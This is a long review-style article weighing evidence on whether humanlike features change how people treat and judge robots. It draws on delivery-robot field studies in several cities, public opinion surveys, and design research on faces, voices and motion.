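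In the pooled studies, the "more humanlike" side of a comparison was sometimes a person. Half of the 14 results on social trust compared a robot with a human, and every robot in that analysis was a humanoid. The pooled figure therefore can't show whether a child would rather confide in a humanoid than in a machinelike robot.

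## Observation of robots in streets, hospitals and homes

Most people in the pooled studies had agreed to look at a robot and say what they thought of it. Researchers use the term "bystander" for someone who meets a robot without having chosen to use it, such as a pedestrian who passes a delivery robot, usually while doing something else. Field researchers have seen bystanders being kind both to plain boxes on wheels and to ones with eyes, but many more people took hardly any notice of either. This suggests that appearance matters less on the street than it seems to in the laboratory.

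### Freeing stuck robots

In autumn 2021, students at San José State University watched Kiwibots, small delivery robots with a screen on the front that shows smiles and frowns. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports that in nine hours the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and that bystanders helped every time. Construction workers freed one from wires on an active building site. In a total of 12 hours of observation, nobody vandalized a robot, and the most common reaction was to take a picture.

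Someone rescued the stuck robot in all twelve cases, but this doesn't show that everyone was willing to help, because the observer would record a rescue even if 50 people walked past before one stopped. The students also surveyed 82 pedestrians, and more than 90% reacted positively to delivery robots. Many had never seen one in person, though, so their answers partly reflect how much they like the idea of delivery robots.

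Pittsburgh was trying out the same make of robot at the time, and people there were less certain to help. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 hours of observation and eight short interviews. One woman found a robot with its front wheel off the edge of the pavement. She spoke to it softly, lifted it out and patted it on the top. A man who found another stuck robot posed his dog in front of it for a photograph and left it there. Late in the pilot, the robots began to sound a siren and display "HELP ME" when they were in trouble. A woman talking on her phone walked straight over to one and pushed it free with her foot. When a thank-you message appeared on its screen, she took a picture because it was "so sweet". Weinberg and colleagues think the written messages encouraged people to help. That is plausible, but they describe only one such rescue in detail,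 which is not enough to compare people's behaviour before and after the change.

Unlike Kiwibots, which have a face of sorts, Starship's delivery robots are faceless, knee-high boxes on six wheels. For *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) watched them for four days in Tallinn, Estonia, in December 2021. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of those days. She saw people help the robots five times and saw no bullying. Three people freed robots from the snow with a foot or a gentle push, one lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and one pressed the button at a crossing.

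Dobrosovestnova also collected 194 social media posts, in which people often called the robots "cute" or "little" and admired how hard they worked. Some people objected to helping the robots at all, including one who wrote that helping gave the company "free labor" and that stuck robots should be left to rust. Dobrosovestnova herself had mixed feelings. She knew how much hidden work went into making the robots a commercial success, but still found herself urging them across the road.

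People will evidently help a robot that has no face, and talk about it as if it were a small person or a pet. They might still be more helpful if it had a face. Some of the robots in Tallinn also had cartoon reindeer stickers for Christmas, so not all of them were completely plain.

The highest rate of help from strangers with cameras comes from TikTok videos, which are bound to exaggerate it. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) analysed 117 videos and found 14 occasions when a robot could not carry on alone. A pedestrian helped on 13 of them. But at least 11 of the 13 helpers were holding the camera or knew that someone was filming, and few people post a video of themselves leaving a robot stuck. The search terms also included "lost" and "why", which tend to turn up robots in difficulty.

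The 2,067 comments under the videos suggest that people readily see human qualities in a box-shaped robot. Commenters called a robot "he" or "she" 87 times, and used words such as "machine" or "vehicle" only 20 times. Among comments on whether the robots should be there, 69% were favourable, but 20% talked of doing something reckless, such as kicking a robot over or ramming it with a car. Nobody in the videos did either, though someone pretended to kick a robot. Threats in comments are therefore a poor guide to what people do on the pavement, although Yu and colleagues excluded videos that looked staged, which may have removed some real aggression.

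### Counting the people who walk past

To find out how often people help robots, researchers also have to count the people who don't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), much the same team, did this in a field test on a university campus in Sydney, described in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*. They built a white box on wheels with an "on delivery" sign, drove it by remote control up to a puddle full of leaves, and left it there as though it couldn't decide whether to go on.

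The designers didn't want the robot to ask for help out loud, because a spoken request can make people feel obliged. Instead, a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open on top of the robot. Anyone curious enough to bend down and look inside saw a picture of the puddle with a written explanation and a request for help, and could answer by speaking. A researcher who was listening then sent the robot onward.

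People intervened 29 times in 15.5 hours. The team also estimated foot traffic at each of three locations, so a rate of intervention can be calculated. On the pavement outside a faculty building, for example, about 7.3 people a minute went past during 6.5 hours of testing, or about 2,850 people in total.

| Location | Estimated passers-by | Interventions | One intervention for about every |
|---|---|---|---|
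| Pavement outside a faculty building | 2,850 | 14 | 200 people |
| Main path to public transport | 9,300 | 10 | 930 people |
| Courtyard | 1,050 | 5 | 210 people |
| All three | 13,200 | 29 | 455 people |

These figures are rough because the team counted pedestrians for only 15 minutes at each place. Groups made 17 of the 29 interventions, so the share of individuals who took part is somewhat higher than the table suggests, but still almost certainly below 1%. On the busiest path, a stuck robot would have waited only about half an hour for help, so people on a busy street can seem helpful even when very few of them stop.

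Most people never noticed the robot. The team added a flagpole that waved, and later a beep, but neither led to significantly more help. They interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on. Nine hadn't realized that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty, but five of them thought they shouldn't touch someone else's property, and three felt unqualified to help. These reasons have little to do with whether the robot resembled a person.

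Yu and colleagues argue that a robot gets more help by making people curious than by asking, because nearly everyone who looked through their robot's lenses went on to help. In an earlier study, a robot asked about 100 people for directions and only 36 finished the conversation. This comparison isn't fair, because someone who bends down to look inside a robot is already interested, whereas the robot in the earlier study approached people who might not have been. To compare the two methods, researchers would need to run both on the same path and count everyone who went by.

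The people who helped the robot mostly enjoyed it. Of the 24 the team interviewed, 10 said they trusted the robot more afterwards and only one trusted it less. Two researchers were operating the robot from nearby, but some people were impressed because they thought it could recognize its own uncertainty and seek help, which would have been a good reason to trust it if true.

### Making room

A bystander can also affect a robot's journey without helping or harming it. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) spent three days following Starship robots around Milton Keynes and Northampton in England, and recorded about 12 hours of video. People rarely paid the robots much attention, but they kept making small adjustments for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another turned sideways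 and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker unloading a delivery pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. When a robot braked for no visible reason, the person walking behind it nearly fell over it.

A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through. When it slowed down, the cleaner told it to hurry up, perhaps partly for the benefit of the researcher who was filming, and gave it a little kick. On the video this looks more like the impatience of someone who has just done a favour and is still waiting to get back to work than like abuse, though a list of incidents would record it as abuse.

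Pelikan and colleagues caution that accommodating a robot isn't the same as accepting it. A pedestrian who steps aside may like the robot, resent it or have no opinion, and the video looks the same in each case. The team's findings differ from those in Tallinn, where Dobrosovestnova saw few people ignore the robots completely. Both cities had the same make of robot, with much the same body, so its appearance probably doesn't explain the difference.

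### Attacks in Philadelphia

Avride's delivery robots began carrying Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia on 10 March 2026. They are white boxes just under three feet tall, with animated eyes that blink and wink. Within days, a man sat on one as it was about to cross a street, while another made a playful kicking motion behind it, according to 6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test* (2026). Someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on the robot.

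Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, reports that a passer-by kicked a robot over at about midnight on 28 March, and that the passer-by and a companion then set it back on its wheels. Avride told reporters that people commonly test robots in a new area and lose interest within a minute or so. The company has an obvious reason to describe an attack as curiosity, but people who hated the robot would probably have left it on its side.

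HitchBOT was a child-sized robot that Canadian researchers sent out to hitchhike. HeraldNet's *Hitchhiking robot destroyed in Philadelphia* describes its cylindrical head, the grin on its digital face and its raised thumb. The robot could not move by itself, so it depended on strangers for lifts. They took it across Canada in 26 days, and it also travelled safely through parts of Europe, as DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015) recounts. Someone in Philadelphia wrecked it on 1 August 2015, two weeks into its American trip.

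Nobody established a motive for the attack. McMaster Daily News' *hitchBOT creators* reports that a surveillance video of it was fake and that the researchers had no interest in finding the vandals. HitchBOT looked more like a person than Avride's robots do, so its destruction is some evidence against the idea that a face protects a robot. So is Ouellette's finding that human features didn't make people less aggressive towards delivery robots. But hitchBOT had the same face when strangers were driving it across Canada.

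The rate of attacks on robots is the number of attacks divided by the number of encounters, but news reports supply only the attacks, and mostly those that somebody filmed. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) provides enough information for a crude estimate. State officials put the Philadelphia fleet at eight robots in the spring, and Avride says that its robots average 10 trips a day each. At that rate, the fleet would have made about 1,500 trips in the 19 days up to the March kicking. There were two publicized incidents in that period, or about one for every 760 trips.

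Pittsburgh's delivery robot pilot produced 17 incident reports, including seven of people kicking a robot, three of people flipping one over or throwing it into a dumpster, and three of vandalism. The robots made about 1,400 trips, all but nine of them simulated deliveries with nothing on board, so these 13 deliberate acts amount to about one for every 108 trips.

People in Pittsburgh were almost certainly not seven times as hostile as people in Philadelphia, where a robot was famously destroyed, even though the rate per trip was about seven times as high. Pittsburgh's figure comes from reports by residents and the robots' operators, whereas Philadelphia's counts only incidents that made the news, so it probably leaves out many kicks. Trips are also a poor measure of how many people had the chance to attack. If each robot in Pittsburgh passed 20 people per trip, there was one deliberate act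 for about every 2,200 encounters, but if it passed 200, there was one for every 22,000. Companies could probably count encounters, since their robots use cameras and other sensors to avoid people, but neither estimate above includes such a count.

Some of the hostility would remain whatever the robots looked like. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that police in October arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old who had made a habit of standing in front of the robots in Philadelphia. Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) explains that she was protesting against the loss of jobs, an objection that a friendlier design wouldn't have answered.

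Other people suspect that the robots are watching them. One passer-by called them "police surveillance bots" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). The newspaper found no proof that the city's robots were working with local police. In Pittsburgh, a painter offered a colleague $30 to urinate on a robot, and the colleague replied that it had cameras and would know if they touched it. Eyes might make a robot more unsettling to people with this worry, though nobody has tested that on the street.

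People in the same city can also be affectionate toward robots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) includes a photograph of a pedestrian petting a robot after asking whether it had a name. Hantula, a researcher at Temple University, told Temple Now that people have always vandalized things and that robots are just a new target. If he is right, it would be more useful to compare attacks on delivery robots with attacks on rental scooters and bus shelters than with how people treat humanoids.

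### Attachment to plain machines

Soldiers and homeowners spend far longer with a robot than a pedestrian does, and some become attached to machines with no face. The soldiers who wanted their own PackBot back are the best-known example. For her 2013 doctoral research at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams. Some had named their robots, and some described feeling angry or sad when a robot was destroyed in the field. They said these feelings didn't affect how they used the robots. That would be reassuring, but interviews can't establish it, and few bomb-disposal specialists would want to admit that they hesitated to put a robot at risk.

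Robot vacuum cleaners are a better test in one respect, because their owners don't rely on them for survival. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues at Georgia Tech interviewed 30 Roomba owners for *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007). Owners gave their Roombas names and personalities, showed them off to visitors and rearranged their homes so that the robots could get around. This fits theories based on movement and unpredictability better than those based on looks, since a Roomba moves by itself and regularly ends up somewhere its owner didn't expect. But owners who agree to be interviewed about their vacuum cleaner are probably fonder of it than most, so the interviews are good evidence that such attachment happens but weak evidence of how common it is.

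Cory Kidd's study of a robot diet coach is different because it included comparison groups. Dieters who had the robot kept up their records for nearly twice as long as those who used paper, and longer than those who had only a touchscreen. The touchscreen result suggests that the robot's advantage wasn't due to the computer program alone. However, the robot added a body, a voice and moving eyes together. To find out whether the eyes mattered, Kidd would have needed a fourth group whose robot talked but had no face.

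### One robot on different wards

In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi found a sharper contrast between wards of a single hospital, where staff worked with an autonomous delivery robot. Maternity staff fitted it into their routine and liked having it around. Surgical and other medical staff resented it. They had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot often ran into difficulty in their busy, cluttered corridors. Many felt it created more work than it saved.

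All the staff used the same kind of robot, so its looks can't explain why they disagreed about it. The wards also shared an employer and a building, so the hospital is better evidence than the streets that setting can matter more than a robot's form. But Mutlu and Forlizzi didn't try a more humanlike robot on either kind of ward. A face might have made surgical staff more patient, or annoyed them further by drawing attention to a machine they wanted out of the way.

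### Why observers can't isolate the effect of a face

People in Tallinn responded with affection to robots that had no eyes, while people in Philadelphia kicked robots that had them. The eyes may not explain this difference, because the two cities differ in at least three other ways that could matter as much.

Novelty may affect how people treat delivery robots, for better or worse. In Tallinn it seems to have led people to smile at the robots and photograph them, while Avride blames it for people sitting on its robots. The operator's reputation may also matter. Dobrosovestnova found that the robots gave local people a sense of pride, and Starship does much of its engineering in Estonia. Philadelphians have no such reason to be proud of Uber, and some see its robots as a threat to delivery workers.

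People's reactions to a robot in the street may also depend on who has to move. A woman in a wheelchair in Pittsburgh told Weinberg and colleagues that she liked the robots' "little face" and felt very safe because they stopped and waited for her. She might have liked their faces less if they had blocked her way. In one of the TikTok videos that Yu and colleagues analysed, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way round a robot, and a man had to step into the road. An observer who sees someone smile or swear at a robot can't tell how much of the reaction is due to its appearance and how much to the width of the pavement.

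A delivery company could separate these causes with its existing robots. Each morning it could switch off the animated eyes on a random half of its fleet, then send all the robots along the same routes. Both halves would then have the same operator, pavements and degree of novelty. If people attack robots on about one trip in 108, as in Pittsburgh, and the eyes halve that rate, the company would need about 5,000 trips with eyes and 5,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Philadelphia's dozen or so robots, at 10 trips a day each, could complete them in about 12 weeks.

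## What people say they want in surveys and interviews

A delivery company could switch its robots' eyes on and off to learn how people treat each version, but this wouldn't show which version people think it should be allowed to use. Researchers can ask that in opinion surveys, which also reach people who have never met a robot. In surveys, more people object to humanlike robots than ask for them, which seems to contradict the pooled laboratory experiments, where people on average liked the more humanlike robots better. This may be partly because survey respondents and participants in the experiments have different robots in mind.

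### Europeans on robots in general

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys provide the longest record. In 2012, 2014 and 2017, face-to-face interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps people without needing constant instructions, such as a co-worker in a factory, a cleaner or a rescuer after a disaster. They then asked whether people had "a very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative view of robots". In 2012, 70% had a positive view. In 2014, 64% did, according to Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots*.

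Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed all three surveys, which covered 80,396 people in 27 countries. They combined this question with two others, on whether robots are good for society and whether they are needed for hard or dangerous jobs, into a score from 0 to 9. The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017, which was still favourable. The drop over the five years was small (d = −0.21). A randomly chosen person from 2012 would have a higher opinion of robots than one from 2017 about 56 times in 100.

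People's comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell further, from 5.09 to 4.17 on another scale from 0 to 9, and nearly all of the fall came after 2014. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly over the same five years, and comfort with driverless cars rose between 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people mostly see a technology's benefits while it is far off, and that the drawbacks come to dominate as it gets closer, but robot surgery and driverless cars were getting closer too. Fear of unemployment may be a better explanation, because a robot at work could take the respondent's own job, while a robot surgeon would take somebody else's.

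In 2014, 82% of people who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60% of those who hadn't, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. Some of that gap must exist because people who already like robots are more likely to buy them. euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on Autonomous Systems published by the EC* (2015) reports that the share of Europeans living or working with robots rose from one in eight in 2012 to one in seven in 2014. Even if experience accounted for the whole 22-point gap, that rise would have increased the share of people with a positive view by less than half a percentage point.

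Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 62% of the 26,415 people interviewed in April and May 2024 viewed the use of robots and AI in the workplace positively, and 32% negatively. The positive share was one point higher than in 2017, but the wording had changed, so it isn't clear that the earlier decline has stopped. The interviewers' examples of robots included automatic supermarket tills, so a person's answer may not reflect an opinion about humanoids.

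### Questions that mention a human form

In 2019 the polling company Kantar telephoned about 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries for SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technology. Interviewers asked how acceptable it was for robots in workplaces and public places to look and behave like humans. The University of Twente's *People prefer robots that look different from them* (2020) reports that 52% did not want such robots and 29% would accept them. Acceptance was highest in South Korea, at 52%, and lowest in France, at 17%.

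The question combines looks with behaviour, so someone who would enjoy a robot with a friendly face, but not one that acts as if it were hurt, has no good way to answer. SIENNA also acknowledges that response rates ranged from 2% to 8%, and that people had to answer at once, with about five minutes for the whole subject of AI and robots. Kantar could correct for reaching too many graduates, but not for people who stayed on the line because robots interested them.

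A survey that United Robotics ran for Euronews used an even broader description. eeDesignIt's *Robot Acceptance Around the World* reports that 60% of 8,000 people in the US, Canada, France, Italy and Germany were uncomfortable with androids and did not want robots to resemble people or have human traits such as limbs or a face. Taken literally, that objection applies to a box-shaped delivery robot with cartoon eyes as well as to a lifelike android.

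Pollsters rarely ask people to choose between the two kinds of robot. Hexagon did so in *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries in October and November 2025. It found that 28% preferred machine-like robots and 22% preferred human-like ones, so half chose neither. The gap was wider in Britain, at 27% to 14%, according to TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*, which calls humanoid forms "clearly unsettling". The figures don't establish that, since people can prefer a machine-like robot without finding a human-like one unsettling. Hexagon, which sells industrial automation technology, concludes that people come to trust robots for what they do and not for how they look. That may be true, but people's preference between the two kinds doesn't show why they come to trust robots.

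On 4 December 2026, YouGov's *Do you think that companies that make robots should or should not* (2026) asked people in Britain whether makers "should or should not be allowed to make them look exactly like humans". The question is about whether the law should allow androids. Someone could find androids repulsive and still see no reason to ban them, or want a ban but be happy to own a humanoid that nobody would mistake for a person.

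### Robots in homes, care and shops

Germans are fairly open to having a humanoid at home. dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026) lists possible tasks such as vacuuming, putting away the shopping and cooking. *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026), from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, also covers what people would pay. In the United States, YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* covers household robots in general, and Capelouto's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (2026) reports a survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy about robots in everyday places.

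| Poll | Robot in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, January 2025, 1,247 adults | Household robot | About two in five were interested |
| Hexagon, nine countries, late 2025, 9,000 adults | Robot | 12% would choose a robot for caregiving, 71% a person |
| Breakwater and YouGov, US, published July 2026 | Robot working in a shop | 39% were comfortable with one at self-checkout |
| dpa-AFX, Germany, August 2026 | Humanlike robot | Almost half could imagine having one at home |
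| Bitkom, Germany, September 2026 | Humanoid household robot | 42% expected them in daily life; 28% would pay at least €5,000 |

The American and German surveys asked different questions in different countries, so comparing their figures can't show that a human form makes no difference. People who can imagine a humanoid at home may also still prefer another kind of robot. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025) showed people pictures of real and imaginary robots. Most preferred robots built for particular jobs to one general-purpose humanoid, though they accepted humanoids for some tasks. Their concerns included space, safety and privacy. The leading worries in the American poll were also practical ones, about cost (60%), reliability (49%) and privacy (48%).

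People prefer humans to robots most strongly for care. In Britain, only 5% would choose a robot to look after sick people, elderly people or children, while 82% would choose a person. In the 2012 Eurobarometer, 61% of people in the UK already wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*

The ethicist Blay Whitby, whom Hexagon quotes, thinks these answers depend on how the pollster describes the robot. He says most people would refuse to be "cared for by a robot" but would welcome technology that helped them stay independent at home, even if it were the same machine. He gives no figures, but another result from the survey supports him, as 68% said they would prefer a robot to a person for lifting and transporting heavy things. Lifting a patient out of bed is both heavy lifting and caregiving,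 so the popularity of a machine that does it may depend on which one the pollster mentions.

In public places, people seem most comfortable with robots they are unlikely to meet. Most Americans in the Breakwater survey were comfortable with robots in stock rooms and loading docks. In Hexagon's survey, 63% were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, compared with 45% for hospitals and 39% for classrooms. In the same survey, 86% considered clear rules for robots essential, but the word "clear" makes that easy to agree with, and the figure doesn't show whether people want any rules about appearance.

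### Are robots cute in Japan and scary in America?

Knight wrote in 2014 that robots are "cute and cuddly" in Japan and "scary" in the United States, and suggested that the reason might be religious. In monotheistic faiths, God creates people, so anyone who builds a humanlike creature invites trouble, as Frankenstein does. In Shinto, objects, animals and people share common spirits that naturally seek harmony, so people can expect a new machine to fit in. Like Frankenstein's creature, the Japanese cartoon robot Astro Boy is rejected by the father figure who had him built, but he later becomes a superhero.

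The surveys give only weak support to the idea that Japanese people are more positive about robots than Westerners are. TechIntelPro's *Hexagon Study Reveals Global Divide in Attitudes Toward Robotics* (2026) reports that 45% of American adults worried about problems when dealing with robots or working beside them. Britain had the highest figure, at 52%, followed by the US and Brazil, and South Korea had the lowest, at 29%. Japan was also in the survey, so its figure must lie between 29% and 45%, which is 0 to 16 points below the American figure. Earlier researchers who compared Japan with Western countries mostly challenged the idea too.

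Americans are not consistently more afraid of robots than people in other countries. In the United Robotics survey, 51% of Americans favoured introducing robots in nurseries and primary schools, while 68% of people in the other four countries rejected the idea.

Religion also explains the other national differences poorly. South Koreans were the most accepting of humanlike robots in SIENNA's survey, but Shinto is not their tradition and many of them are Christians. Denmark and Greece are both historically Christian, yet in 2024, 86% of people in Denmark and 48% in Greece had a positive view of robots and AI at work. Knight allows that stories can shape expectations whatever people now believe, but that makes the theory hard to test with a survey.

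Hexagon's preferred explanation for the differences is exposure to robots. In China, 75% of adults had encountered a robot in real life and 63% would be comfortable with one at home, compared with 30% and 32% in Britain. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of exposure. Nationality may not matter much anyway. Gnambs and Appel found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in Europeans' general opinion of robots, though the share could be larger in a sample that included Asia.

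### Disagreement over wellbeing robots

Group discussions involve few people but let them explain their views. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops held at the University of Cambridge about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science and four academics from the humanities and social sciences.

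The festival visitors could try either QTrobot, a childlike humanoid 90 cm tall, or Misty, a toy-like robot 36 cm tall with a head, stubby arms and treads. One visitor chose Misty for its "really cute face", then asked whether humanlike robots should be used for this purpose at all. Another chose QTrobot because it was more humanoid and "I can sit and chat with it like a therapist". That visitor, an engineer, thought looks and cuteness should be background concerns in designing such a robot.

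The two visitors' views may have been consistent, since a person can be charmed by a robot's face and also suspect that a machine shouldn't charm people who are distressed. A survey with one question about humanlike robots would have recorded only part of what each visitor thought.

A third visitor preferred Misty because QTrobot seemed "more masculine and looked down on me". QTrobot was standing on a table, so a lower table might have lessened the feeling of being looked down on. Both robots had faces, so the visitors' choices are better evidence of which kinds of humanlike design people prefer than of whether they want humanlike design at all.

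The academics were the most critical group. One worried that once such a robot exists, people will assume they ought to use it. But the academics had seen only a video, so Axelsson and colleagues can't tell whether their profession made them more sceptical or whether trying a robot had made the festival visitors less so. Much of the disagreement had little to do with how the robots looked. For example, the academics said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data.

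### The robot people have in mind

People who read "humanlike robot" in a questionnaire have to imagine the robot themselves, so their answers depend partly on what they picture. In a hypothetical example, 30% of people picture an android and 80% of them object to it, while the other 70% picture a small plastic humanoid and 40% of them object. Total opposition is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52%. If a popular film about a murderous android then leads half the public to picture an android, opposition rises to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%, even though people's opinion of each kind of robot has not changed.

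This could explain much of the apparent conflict with the laboratory results. The pooled experiments mostly used robots that were far from lifelike, such as Nao. Someone who tells a pollster that robots shouldn't look human might still like Nao.

The word "robot" causes a similar problem, because respondents may picture different machines when they hear it. In 2012, Europeans were more likely to picture an instrument-like machine than a humanlike one. Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants* describes a Brookings survey of 2,021 American internet users in which 61% were uncomfortable with robots in their homes and 16% were comfortable. Meanwhile, Americans were buying smart speakers and connected appliances. Some of those who said they were uncomfortable may have been thinking of robots from films, even though they had a robot vacuum cleaner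 at home.

Pollsters could reduce the problem by showing everyone the same pictures, as Radka and colleagues did, or by asking people what they imagine. Burdett, Ikari and Nakawake asked British adults and children aged 4 to 13 to describe what a robot looks like and to choose between social, machine-like and human-like robots. With both answers, researchers can check whether the people who dislike humanlike robots are the ones who picture something alarming.

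### After a few weeks at home

Even a good picture can't show people what living with a robot will be like. The robot may break down, take up space in the kitchen or say the same thing every morning, so a person who likes the picture may be tired of the robot within a month. In Knight's legend of the talking seat-belt warning, drivers invited their neighbours to hear the warning but later came to resent it. Answering a survey question also takes no money and little effort, whereas keeping a robot takes a good deal more of each.

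Opinions can also improve with use. In Cory Kidd's study of a robot diet coach, most of the people who had the robot named it, and they called it "he" or "she" in interviews. Asking them about humanlike machines in the home before the study would not have captured this attachment, because it had not yet formed. But one man who had volunteered to have a robot never turned it on.

When people's behaviour contradicts what they said earlier, the behaviour is the better guide for a company that needs to know whether customers will keep using a robot. But it isn't always the better guide to what people want. A woman who said that robots shouldn't look human, and then grew fond of one that did, may still not want her widowed father to have a humanlike robot.

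## What the evidence supports in robot design

Makers decide how humanlike a robot will be by choosing particular features, such as a head, eyes or a voice, each with its own drawbacks. Researchers have tested some of these features on hundreds of people but have hardly tested others.

### Body shape and size

A humanlike body raises expectations a little, as Kopecka and Such found with household robots, and it might also change how people talk to a robot. In *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 42 people at an academic conference spoke for two or three minutes with either ERICA, an android that resembles a woman, or TELECO, a humanoid with a screen for a face. Both robots used the same conversation software and gestures. People spoke to ERICA in more complex sentences and hesitated or repeated themselves less,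 about 8 times per conversation compared with 13 for TELECO. But the researchers compared the two groups on 21 measures, and none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance after they allowed for that many comparisons.

A robot with a lifelike body also needs lifelike movement and speech. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) cites research in which people found an android more uncanny when it moved jerkily or had an unsuitable voice. The paper's model squares the difference between how humanlike the robot looks and how humanlike its movement is, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the penalty. The squaring is an assumption, but the experiments support the general idea that a mismatch makes a robot more uncanny. A maker who can afford realistic skin but not realistic movement would probably do better with a plainer body.

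Very few studies have varied a robot's size while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of size on liking or trust is mostly guesswork, but its effect on space can be calculated. If a pavement is 1.5 metres wide and a wheelchair needs 0.7 metres, a robot 0.6 metres wide that keeps to the edge leaves 20 centimetres to spare, while one 0.8 metres wide leaves no spare room. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), which draws on interviews with people who have mobility disabilities, warns that delivery robots can become obstacles on walkways.

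### Faces and eyes

The best evidence about faces on delivery robots comes from a university campus in Linz, Austria. In *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots*, Gankhuyag, Talay and colleagues (2024) drove a remote-controlled, box-shaped robot past 799 pedestrians. The robot had a printed happy face, a printed angry face or no face.

Pedestrians were more likely to smile if the robot had a face, whether happy or angry. Removing the face lowered the odds of a smile (the chance of a smile divided by the chance of no smile) by 72%, though the paper incorrectly calls this a drop in probability. For a young man who reacted to the robot, the paper's model implies a 31% chance of smiling at the happy face and an 11% chance with no face.

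However, the happy face didn't clearly help the robot get noticed. About 59% of women engaged with the faceless robot, nearly always just by looking at it, compared with 51% for the happy one. Among men, the figures were 77% and 79%. The angry face got the most attention from both men and women. The observers could presumably see which face was on the robot, which may have influenced what they counted as a smile. They also didn't measure whether a face made people more likely to help the robot or less likely to damage it. Still, a printed face costs almost nothing, so a company that wants people to smile at its robot could reasonably try one.

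The discomfort caused by a robot's unsettling face can persist over repeated meetings. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, describes an experiment in which 49 people met a robot with a projected face in several sessions, days apart. A face that blended human and mechanical features caused more discomfort at first. People grew more comfortable over the sessions, but the differences between the faces remained.

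*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that cute robot faces seem more trustworthy, but that critics have called cuteness in home robots a dark pattern, meaning a design that manipulates users.

Robot eyes are better justified when they give people useful information. TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), a summary of the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, gives the example of an eye movement that signals what the robot is processing. If a factory arm's eyes turned towards the next bin, a worker could see where the gripper was about to go, which blinking alone would not show.

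### Voices, names and stories

People don't necessarily prefer to talk to the most human-sounding voice. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, asked listeners to compare synthetic voices with actors. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in 19% of comparisons, but would rather have talked to it in 36%. They preferred the most popular system in 49% of its comparisons, about level with the actors. Listeners tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses. The experiment didn't involve robots, so it can't show which voice suits a machinelike one, but a maker who tests voices only for human likeness could easily choose one that people would less like to talk to.

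A robot's body may not make up for a poor voice. In a pilot for *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026), six people solved a crossword with help from a small humanoid and from a voice-only assistant that used the same language model. They rated the voice-only assistant more helpful, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the humanoid, and mentioned its more natural voice. The sample is far too small to be conclusive.

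Giving a robot a name and a life story costs little, but it seems to have very little effect on how people respond. The pooled studies of robots found almost no effect of framing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that humanlike wording also hardly changed people's views of language models and recommendation systems. A robot's label is probably better used to describe its job accurately.

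### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A plain robot can be easier to live with if people can tell what it is about to do. Anca Dragan and colleagues call motion "legible" if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's intention from it. Predictable motion is what people would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a robot reaching towards one of two neighbouring targets. A straight path is efficient and predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either target. A path that curves away from the wrong target early is longer but more legible.

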